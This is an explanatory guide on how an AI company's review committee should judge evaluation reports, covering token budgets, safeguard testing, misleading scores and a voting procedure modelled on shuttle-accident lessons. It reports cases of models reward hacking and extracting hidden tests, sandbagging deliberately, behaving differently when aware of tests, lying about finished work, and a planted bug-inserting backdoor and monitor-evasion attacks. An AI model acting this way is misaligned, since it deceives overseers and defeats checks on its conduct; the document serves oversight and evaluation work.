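In one of AISI's cyber range evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The score at 100 million tokens was therefore a lower bound on what the models could do, and a model that had failed by that point might have succeeded with more tokens.

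If the evaluator credits a run with any success it achieves, a larger token budget can add successes but can't take any away. The share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens, S(t), therefore either rises or stays level as t increases. This assumes that the successes are genuine and that the user can recognise one. A person who took the model's last answer would sometimes do worse, because models occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one.

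A small token budget hurts performance most on long tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the tokens needed for hacking and software tasks rose with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person an hour took a model millions of tokens, and tasks that would take a week took billions. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours.

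Newer models also gain more from larger token budgets, so a limit that was fair to an older model may hide much of what a newer one can do. AISI estimated that the strongest recent models, given 2.5 million tokens, could complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks that take about 14 hours. If the evaluator had saved money by testing the coding assistant with the budget used for its predecessor, the committee might have seen only a small part of the improvement.

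Some tests don't need an enormous budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget typically used in published evaluations with a much larger one, averaging the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
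| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

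The committee can ask for the score at half the budget as well as at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues use the two to estimate how fast performance is still rising:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1. If the coding assistant breaks into 11 of 20 networks with 25 million tokens and 14 with 50 million, its score rises from 55% to 70%, a growth of about 50. That rate can't continue for long, because the score can't pass 100%, but it shows that the evaluator stopped too early to find the limit.

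A level curve shows the limit only for the setup tested, because a cap on the number of steps or a poor harness can flatten it. If the evaluator runs out of money while the curve is still rising, the evaluator should report this, and the approver can then consider whether a likely attacker could afford to go further. An attack that is too expensive for most criminals today may become cheap as token prices fall.

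### The attacker's resources

To test safeguards, an evaluator needs them configured exactly as they will be for customers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues that regulators need access to models both with and without safeguards.

The testers also need the same skill, time and tools as the attackers the safeguards are claimed to stop. If the coding assistant's builders claim only that its safeguards stop curious customers, a few testers typing requests for an afternoon may be enough. If they claim the safeguards stop professional criminals, the testers should be experts who can write their own software and keep trying when something fails. OpenAI warns that a weaker test could miss both how likely an attack is to succeed and how severe it could become.

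Too much effort can mislead as well. If ten specialists took three months to get past a model's protections, their success would be weak evidence of what a beginner could do. The Decoder reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's protections, which is short enough to worry a committee concerned about expert misuse but doesn't show how long a beginner would need.

When testers fail to bypass the safeguards, the committee should ask how hard they tried. "Two specialists failed in 40 hours" is a more useful description of a test than "the safeguards are robust", even if both describe the same test, because it includes who tried and for how long. STREAM similarly asks evaluators to describe the rigour of their attempts, for example by giving the time they spent.

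### Time and access

Outside evaluators rarely get to do everything they planned. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, and it covers only the longest period, not how long the other evaluators had.

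METR included caveats in its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. It wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Uuk), meaning that it couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. METR also said it had limited access to information that was important for interpreting the results.

The first caveat affects failures much more than successes. Completing a task showed that o3 could do it, but o3 might have failed a task either because it lacked the ability or because it deliberately underperformed. METR's results could therefore show some of what o3 could do, but they were weaker evidence of what it couldn't. Uuk concludes that METR couldn't have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

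The second caveat is harder to use because missing information could change the interpretation in either direction. The committee should ask the evaluator what was missing, then ask the company to provide it before the decision.

These caveats apply to o3 and shouldn't count against OpenAI's later evaluations. For GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

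A committee can sort other limits in the same way, by asking which conclusions would survive them. The examples below are invented.

| What the evaluator of the coding assistant couldn't do | How it could affect the result | What the committee can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Test a version that doesn't refuse | It could hide dangerous abilities | How the assistant responds to ordinary users |
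| Finish the longest tasks | It could make the assistant look less capable | The assistant can do at least what it completed |
| Attack the final safeguards | It could hide new weaknesses or miss repairs | How well the earlier safeguards held |
| Find out whether training included the test tasks | It could make the assistant look more capable | Very little until someone tries new tasks |

An evaluation report may have no caveats because its author had complete access, or because the author left out the evaluation's limits. It therefore isn't necessarily better than a report with a page of caveats.

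### What the report must contain

The committee can answer these questions only if the evaluator writes down the details. OpenAI's guidance, the International Network's document and STREAM call for much of the same information, but with different emphases.

| The committee's question | OpenAI, May 2026 | International Network, July 2026 | STREAM, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the claim? | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The purpose and a precise definition of what the test measures | The ability concerned, and the scores that would rule it in or out |
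| Which harms did it cover? | Enough about the tasks to show the skills or failures tested | What the test covers and leaves out | The threat model, major limitations and a sample question |
| Which system did the evaluator test? | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Model version, provider, code version and settings | Exact versions, and how they differ from the deployed model |
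| Were the safeguards on? | The configuration tested | On or off, with the reason, and any attempts to get past them | The safeguards active in each test, and how rigorous any attempts to get past them were |
| How did the evaluator draw out performance? | Harness choices, and how closely the test matches the claim | Settings tried, discarded and chosen, and how the evaluator split the tasks | Prompts, tools, sampling, harness and any retraining |
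| How large was the budget? | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Reasoning effort and number of trials | Limits such as maximum time or tokens |
| How long did staff have to consider the results? | Not listed | Not listed | An estimate, such as the number of days |

The International Network wrote mainly for evaluators running existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out safeguard tests and agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, though it says many of its practices also apply to agentic tests. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although much of it would suit other subjects. OpenAI wrote its list with agentic systems and safeguards in mind, so it fits the coding assistant best.

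These evaluators test OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI hopes its recommendations will inform national and international standards. Its advice to draw out a model's strongest performance will often make its own models look more dangerous, and AISI's research supports that advice. The committee should be more careful with the suggestion that Codex could serve as a common harness for comparing different companies' models. Codex is open source, but OpenAI develops it, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than a competitor's.

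The rules on secrecy differ too. OpenAI allows omissions for security or confidentiality but doesn't say who should check them. Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive details out of a public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms what it saw. An internal committee should normally receive the full report, with limits on who can read the most dangerous parts.

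Following a reporting standard doesn't make an evaluation good. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet all of STREAM's criteria even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. None of the three reporting standards has a separate item for time or access that an evaluator requested but didn't get, so the committee should add one.

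For the coding assistant, an adequate entry could be short. The evaluator might report that the release candidate, running without safeguards but with web access and compaction, broke into 11 of 20 simulated networks within 25 million tokens and 14 within 50 million. The evaluator would add that the networks had no active defenders, that it had asked for three weeks and received two, and that nobody had tested whether the assistant leaks its users' passwords. The committee could then accept the result as a lower bound on the assistant's ability to break into undefended networks, and ask for a separate test for password leaks before the approver decides.

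## Do the results support the conclusion?

The coding assistant's 14 successes in 20 networks are a lower bound only if they are genuine. In three of those networks, the assistant might have found a file of passwords the evaluator left there by mistake. The score would be the same either way, so somebody has to read the records of the runs.

*Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues in a Princeton-led group, argues that evaluators must examine every step an agent takes as well as the final outcome. This is slow and expensive. Agents produce so much text that evaluators use other AI systems to search it, and those systems need testing too.

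### How a score can mislead

OpenAI asks evaluators to look for five problems before relying on a score: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. Some make a model look more capable than it is, and others less.

In reward hacking, a model earns credit through a shortcut. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested a time horizon of roughly 13 hours at 50% reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check them and decide the scores.

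METR's long-task estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes treats cheating as equivalent to solving them. A committee needs to see all three estimates. The cheating is also evidence about the model's behaviour, because a coding assistant that looks for hidden tests in an evaluation may do the same in a customer's project.

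Refusals lower the score on a capability test even if the model could have done the task. The evaluator should report how many samples they affected, so the committee can see how many of the coding assistant's six unsuccessful break-ins were refusals. On a safety test, refusals usually raise the score, which can also mislead. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, in which a model refuses every question about suicide. That model would do well on a test that counts refusals, even though it wouldn't give a person in crisis the sympathy and help finding human support that they needed. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers.

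Contamination means the model has seen the tasks or their answers, either in training or while browsing during the test. It makes a model look more capable on a capability test and can make it look safer on a safety test. Evaluators can reduce it by using new or private tasks, and check for it by testing whether the model knows details it shouldn't. If the coding assistant can name the machines in a test network before connecting to it, the evaluator should discard that network.

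Broken tasks, such as those with a missing file, a service that keeps crashing, or a wrong answer key, usually make a model look less capable. OpenAI considers these faults common enough to check for routinely. Tasks that no model has solved, such as the 198 in ExploitGym, are a sensible place to start checking. A person can show that such a task is solvable by completing it with the same tools.

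The grader can also be faulty, particularly if it is another AI model. Anthropic warned in a November paper that AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own company. A grader might pass a dangerous answer because it comes with a warning. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

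Sandbagging is probably the hardest of the five to rule out, because a model that fails on purpose can look like one that lacks the ability. GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

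Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading transcripts, testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or training the model on similar tasks to see if its score jumps. Anthropic had an AI grader check 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's tests of dangerous abilities for sandbagging and refusals, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also compared scores across generations of models. On some tests of covert behaviour, scores rose at a plausible rate, and Anthropic doubted that the model could have faked a score to fit the trend. But Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests. It thought sandbagging was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

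### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo and OpenAI tested for this by editing the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes before it acts. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert action from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a correlation would be. The effect was partial, since o3 still acted covertly 13.2% of the time when the passages were left in.

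Evaluators often look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it knows it is being tested, but models don't always write this down. Anthropic found written signs of awareness in Mythos Preview 0.8% of the time, and signs in the model's internal activity 6.5% of the time. Forkast reports that Apollo found written awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write about its suspicions less.

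Awareness of being tested also makes the good result in Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 harder to interpret. On one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. OpenAI reports moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of the samples with that incentive and 0% of those without it. It also reports that the model described the task in some of its reasoning as a "sandbagging/deception eval".

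A committee may infer that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag on these questions, because a score of 99.6% leaves almost no room for hidden ability. The good result also doesn't come only from the samples with signs of awareness. Even if every wrong answer was in the 48% without them, the model got more than 99% of that group right.

The committee can't infer that GPT-5.5 would try equally hard on a test of dangerous abilities that didn't look like a test of its honesty. It can't assume the model was unaware in the other 48% of samples, since the model may notice a test without writing that it did. It also can't conclude that the model behaved well because it noticed the test. The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test, so the evaluator could try a less obvious incentive.

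Apollo argues that evaluators without access to a model's internal workings should assume that the model is always aware of being tested and that this affects their results. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but the assumption is a sensible precaution for tests of behaviour. It matters less when a model passes a capability test, because the model has the ability whether or not it was aware of being tested.

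#### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic held that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested posed a low risk to its overall conclusions. It relied mainly on records of employees using the model for real work, where there was no test to recognise. It also repeated some tests while suppressing the internal activity associated with awareness. The suppression modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

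Anthropic acknowledges gaps in both kinds of evidence. Records of internal use cover ordinary work, which rarely includes extreme situations, and they can't inform the first decision to let employees use a model. Anthropic also had no direct evidence that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested would reliably expose one that behaved badly only when it thought a situation was real. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in a later risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

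### Would the evaluation have found the problem?

A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. In the invented example, the probability of finding a problem that exists, or detection rate, was 80% for the stronger test and 30% for the weaker one. Nobody knows the detection rate of a real alignment assessment, but a company can learn something about it by deliberately putting a flaw in a model and seeing whether its auditors find it.

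Anthropic has run four exercises of this kind on the alignment audits it uses in practice. For the latest one, it trained a model to put bugs into code only after the model had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file, and the audit missed it. Anthropic says its audits caught the flawed models in all three earlier exercises, but it had worked hard to hide the flaw in only one of those.

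The other results are encouraging but limited. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones. But the three models hadn't been trained to conceal their behaviour. In another study, a fully automated audit caught odd behaviour in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed was sandbagging on research that could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

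The sample of three flawed models is also small. A method that detects only 37% of flawed models would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so catching all three can't rule out a detection rate that low at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, which nobody has shown.

A detection rate can change completely depending on how an attack is hidden. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the automated system that Anthropic uses to monitor its models' work inside the company. The current version of the monitor scored 14 out of 15 against attacks generated by AI models, but it caught about 0% of attacks that used the best human strategy. A committee that was told only the first figure would think the monitor catches almost every attack.

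Anthropic says its audits may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never during the audit and internal use, and it relies on other protections as well. Its monitors detected the bugs that the latest flawed model introduced, and its training checks flagged the data used to create that model. This is a good argument if the protections fail for different reasons. Anthropic also points out that the flaw would not have appeared in its staff's current use of models, but could have if they had adopted a new tool. A committee that accepts this argument should ask for another review when internal use changes.

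### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the evaluator gives the coding assistant 50 ordinary jobs and it never destroys any data. If the jobs are independent and represent real use, and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

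For 50 jobs, p is 5.8%. For larger numbers of jobs, p is approximately 3 divided by the number of jobs. The table shows how many failures a day could still occur in a product with a million uses a day after different numbers of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still open | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 58,000 |
| 299 | 1% | About 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
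| About 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But a test of 50 jobs would have a 99.5% chance of missing a flaw that destroys data in one job out of 10,000.

The limits also assume that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, 50 jobs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11.6%. One detected failure in 50 would raise the limit from 5.8% to about 9.1%, even with a perfect grader.

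#### Trials that aren't independent

METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Repeating one of those tasks shows very little about how the model would do on a different one.

If the coding assistant's 50 jobs were ten jobs repeated five times, and each job always turned out the same way, the evaluator would have only ten independent trials. The clean result would then not rule out a failure rate as high as 26% across all jobs. The committee should ask how many different situations the evaluator tested, as well as how many times it ran the model.

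#### Trials that don't represent use

A larger test doesn't help if it covers the wrong situations. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over longer conversations. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. More single prompts would have made the single-prompt rates more precise, but no better at predicting the rates in conversations.

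Test results also depend on the model's settings. Turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of conversational attacks by more than 40 percentage points, so a test with reasoning on would badly underestimate the risk to customers who leave it off.

Tests can also overstate how common a failure is. Anthropic urges caution about failure rates from audits that search for interesting failures, because researchers may tailor the scenarios to the models they are testing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly warns that people can easily misread staged experiments in which models lie or blackmail someone. If the coding assistant deletes files in 30% of scenarios designed to make it do so, the committee knows that this can happen but not how often customers would see it.

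The average failure rate can be the wrong measure for attacks, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it. The committee therefore needs to know how hard such a prompt is to find and whether the company would notice its use.

### Thresholds set in advance

Somebody has to decide what score would be worrying, preferably before anyone knows the result. If a company sets its limit after seeing the coding assistant break into 14 of 20 networks, a limit of 15 may come to seem reasonable.

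The evaluator also needs to set the scoring rule before the test. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and 71 hours if they were left out, so that choice alone would have decided whether the model fell below or above a 40-hour limit. A committee could have the evaluator record in advance the limit, how shortcuts and refusals will be treated, the number of runs, and what happens if the result is too uncertain to place the model on either side of the limit.

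Uncertainty matters most when the score is near the limit. Fourteen successes in 20 independent and representative networks give a success rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. If the limit is 80%, the assistant's measured rate is below it, but its true rate might not be. A cautious committee would require the whole interval to fall below the limit, or ask for tests on more networks.

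Without a plan, an evaluator can also choose among several versions of the same test. Anthropic's November paper notes that results can change with seemingly minor details, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one version, independently of the others. If the evaluator runs four versions and reports only the best result, the model has a 76% chance of appearing to pass. Reporting all four results would also show any versions the model failed.

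An evaluator may need to change a planned scoring rule because the test contains broken tasks or the model finds a shortcut that nobody anticipated. This is acceptable if the report gives the date of the change, the reason for it and the result under both versions. The committee can then judge whether the change corrected a mistake or just brought the model within the limit.

### Conclusions stronger than the data

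Even a sound result can support only a limited conclusion. Anthropic admits that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

The GPT-5.5 evaluation shows how much the wording of a conclusion matters. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models it tested. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Both findings can be true because Apollo's conclusion was a comparison and concerned catastrophic harm, so it would be wrong to shorten it to "outside testers found no deception."

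Laboratory results may also not hold in use. Chen and colleagues point to a randomised trial by METR in which developers using AI tools took longer to finish tasks, contrary to expectations. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for a model on its own can't establish how well its behaviour will match what people want once it is in use. The model's tools, instructions and users can all change what it does.

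A committee can check this by comparing each conclusion in the evaluation report with the narrowest one the results would support. The examples below are invented.

| Result for the coding assistant | Conclusion in the draft report | Conclusion the committee could accept |
|---|---|---|
| It destroyed no data in 50 varied, ordinary jobs | It doesn't destroy data | It probably destroys data in fewer than 5.8% of such jobs |
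| It refused 98% of single harmful requests | Its safeguards are robust | It usually refuses a harmful request made once, without further pressure |
| It answered honestly in a test it appeared to recognise | It is honest | It was honest in this test, and its behaviour elsewhere remains uncertain |
| It deleted files in 30% of scenarios built to provoke it | It will delete files for 30% of users | It can delete files under pressure, at an unknown rate in ordinary use |

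## How should the committee reach and record its verdict?

Once the committee decides which conclusions the results support, it has to agree on a verdict and get it to the approver unchanged. In a workable procedure, the members read the full report in advance, question the evaluator without the team that built the model in the room, and vote on the evaluation before anyone votes on deployment. They then write down their reasons, any dissent and any conditions.

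No source sets out this whole procedure. Some steps come from spaceflight, the US Navy, banking and drug regulation. Others are inferences, mostly from two space shuttle accidents in which NASA or its contractors had relevant evidence that never reached the people in charge, or reached them in a weakened form.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how Thiokol's managers came to reverse that advice.

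Thiokol and NASA staff at three sites discussed the cold by telephone, starting before all the charts had arrived by fax. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and by one engineer's account nobody outside management spoke in favour of it. A senior vice president asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, that Thiokol would recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody replied.

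Lund had to give a technical judgement and make a management decision at the same time. If Thiokol had voted on the two separately, the engineers' judgement would have been on record before anyone could ask Lund to change hats. The managers could still have recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who kept objecting, told the commission that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

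The burden of proof had also shifted. Lund was used to showing NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol couldn't prove it, because the worst leak of soot past an O-ring had come on the coldest flight, but another flight had leaked at 75°F. A committee that asks whether the evidence proves a model dangerous will let through many weak evaluations, so it should ask whether the evidence supports the company's claim.

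Hardy's promise not to launch against Thiokol's advice gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so anyone who wanted a launch had to get the company to change its advice. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. An AI company's committee could face the same pressure if its verdict were the only obstacle to a launch. An approver who can openly overrule the committee has less reason to pressure its members.

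The most senior officials never heard about the argument. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, telephoned the head of the shuttle programme at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he thought the issue had been resolved at his own level. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known. The committee should therefore send its verdict straight to the approver and include objections that the majority considers settled.

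### The Columbia investigators' proposal

The shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck its wing during launch. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for letting the shuttle programme control its own schedule, costs, safety, technical standards and exceptions to those standards. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the journalist Graham Warwick.

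The board called for an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to waive a technical standard. NASA later set one up in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, according to a task group's findings published by SpaceRef.

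The power to waive standards mattered because shuttle managers had used it freely. Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy had restricted launches because of O-ring damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without the most senior officials knowing. By 2003, NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The team building an AI model could similarly skip a test "just for this launch" for several launches in a row. The committee can prevent this by giving every exception an expiry date that only the committee can extend.

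The Columbia investigators also objected to the use of slides. The engineers who assessed the foam damage gave a 40-minute briefing, which was reduced to a three-minute item at the main management meeting. The engineers noted near the bottom of one slide that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in their test data. By contrast, the Navy's nuclear reactor programme expects formal written recommendations that other experts have reviewed.

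An independent body can still fail. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office, but the office had no direct authority over safety work, and the programmes it was meant to check still funded much of that work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's damage but were largely silent.

### The meeting

A committee could apply these lessons in seven steps:

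1. The evaluator sends the full report directly to the members at least five working days before the meeting. The building team adds a description of the proposed deployment and a list of changes since the tested version.
2. Members declare their interests. Anyone who built the model, ran the evaluation or stands to gain from the launch can answer questions, but leaves before the discussion and doesn't vote.
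3. Each remaining member writes down a provisional verdict and their main doubt, before hearing anyone else's.
4. The evaluator presents the report, and the building team can correct factual errors. The building team then leaves, and the members question the evaluator alone.
5. The members vote on the evaluation, and each explains their vote.
6. The secretary writes up the verdict, the reasons and any dissent. The members check the text and send it to the approver.
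7. The approver considers deployment.

The Navy's practice supports the written report and the recording of dissent. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards and executives receive full, unredacted audit reports. The provisional verdicts, the private session, the order of the votes and the five-day period are inferences. For comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which consults committees of outside experts on some drugs, says in its meeting notices that it intends to publish background material at least two business days before a meeting.

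The recusal rule is stricter than the American heart associations' rule, which lets conflicted members join the discussion. It's stricter because the Columbia investigators found that people lower in a hierarchy often keep quiet in front of their superiors. A junior evaluator is unlikely to criticise a test plan while the executive who approved it is listening.

The wording of the question also matters. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's committee on cancer drugs, whose members vote yes or no and then explain why, in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. Of 990 explanations, 9.3% showed that the member found the vote difficult. The estimated rate was about 4% when the FDA asked whether to approve a drug and about 19% when it asked whether to keep or withdraw an approved use. One member believed a drug should be approved but struggled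 because the FDA had instead asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks. An AI committee could agree on one question in advance, such as "Does this evaluation tell the approver enough about these risks for this deployment?"

A committee that also approves deployment can hold separate votes on the two questions and sign its verdict on the evaluation before it hears the commercial case. The separation won't be perfect, because members will usually have some idea of what a launch is worth. None of these precedents tests whether separating the votes changes how people vote.

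### Four verdicts

A simple yes or no would force the committee to treat a report with one missing test like a report full of errors. Four verdicts give it enough choice:

| Verdict | When it fits | What the approver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the evaluation | It covers the proposed deployment well enough | Deploy or refuse, using the results |
| Rely on it for a narrower use | It is sound for fewer users, fewer tools or a shorter period | Deploy within those limits, or refuse |
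| Return it for named tests | A gap that the evaluator can fill might change the decision | Wait for the tests, or refuse |
| Reject it | The results are unreliable even for what the evaluator tested | Commission a new evaluation, or refuse |

The second verdict has a precedent in the Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy limited how deep its submarines could go and how they could manoeuvre until each had passed an independent recertification. The bank supervisors' exception for urgent needs works similarly. The limits have to be enforceable. For example, restricting access to trusted customers works only if someone checks who the customers are.

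The third and fourth verdicts are inferences, although FDA committees have sometimes advised waiting for a particular trial. When the committee returns an evaluation, it should say which results would satisfy it. Otherwise, the team building the model may face new demands at every meeting. The committee should reject an evaluation only in cases such as when the model was exposed to the test answers or a manager altered the scores.

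The committee can give different verdicts on different risks. It might rely on an evaluation's findings about hacking and return the findings about privacy.

### The record

The record has to make sense to someone who wasn't at the meeting, including an investigator a year later. It should contain:

- the exact version, tools, safeguards and proposed use that the committee considered
- the verdict, how each member voted, and the reasons
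- any dissent, in the dissenting member's own words
- every condition, with one named owner, a due date and the consequence of missing it
- the changes that would reopen the matter.

Leaders in the Navy's reactor programme encourage minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to examine the proposal critically itself. The chair of an AI committee could do the same after a unanimous vote by asking what evidence would have changed the result.

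Conditions are easy to forget once a model is in use. The Federal Reserve notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The committee can go further and have permission lapse automatically when an owner misses a deadline, so that delay doesn't benefit the people who wanted fewer conditions.

Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings lapse when a key assumption stops being true, and they warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A committee would reopen the matter after any change that calls for another evaluation, or after a weakened safeguard, a larger token budget, a new group of users or a serious incident. The chair and the evaluator could clear trivial changes between meetings, as long as they log them.

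#### Who can overrule the committee

The committee will sometimes be wrong, and a company may sometimes have to act before it can meet. Under the Columbia investigators' proposal, programme managers couldn't waive a technical standard. A company could similarly bar the building team and product executives from overruling the committee, and let only the chief executive do so. The chief executive would write down the reasons, set an expiry date and tell the board of directors the same day. The committee's verdict would stay in the record unchanged. All of this is inference, and a determined chief executive could still overrule the committee. But the directors would at least know about it, unlike the officials above Mulloy.

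*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers some of the same choices. It lists five: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. A company should settle these in the committee's charter before the first difficult case, while nobody knows whose launch the rules will delay.

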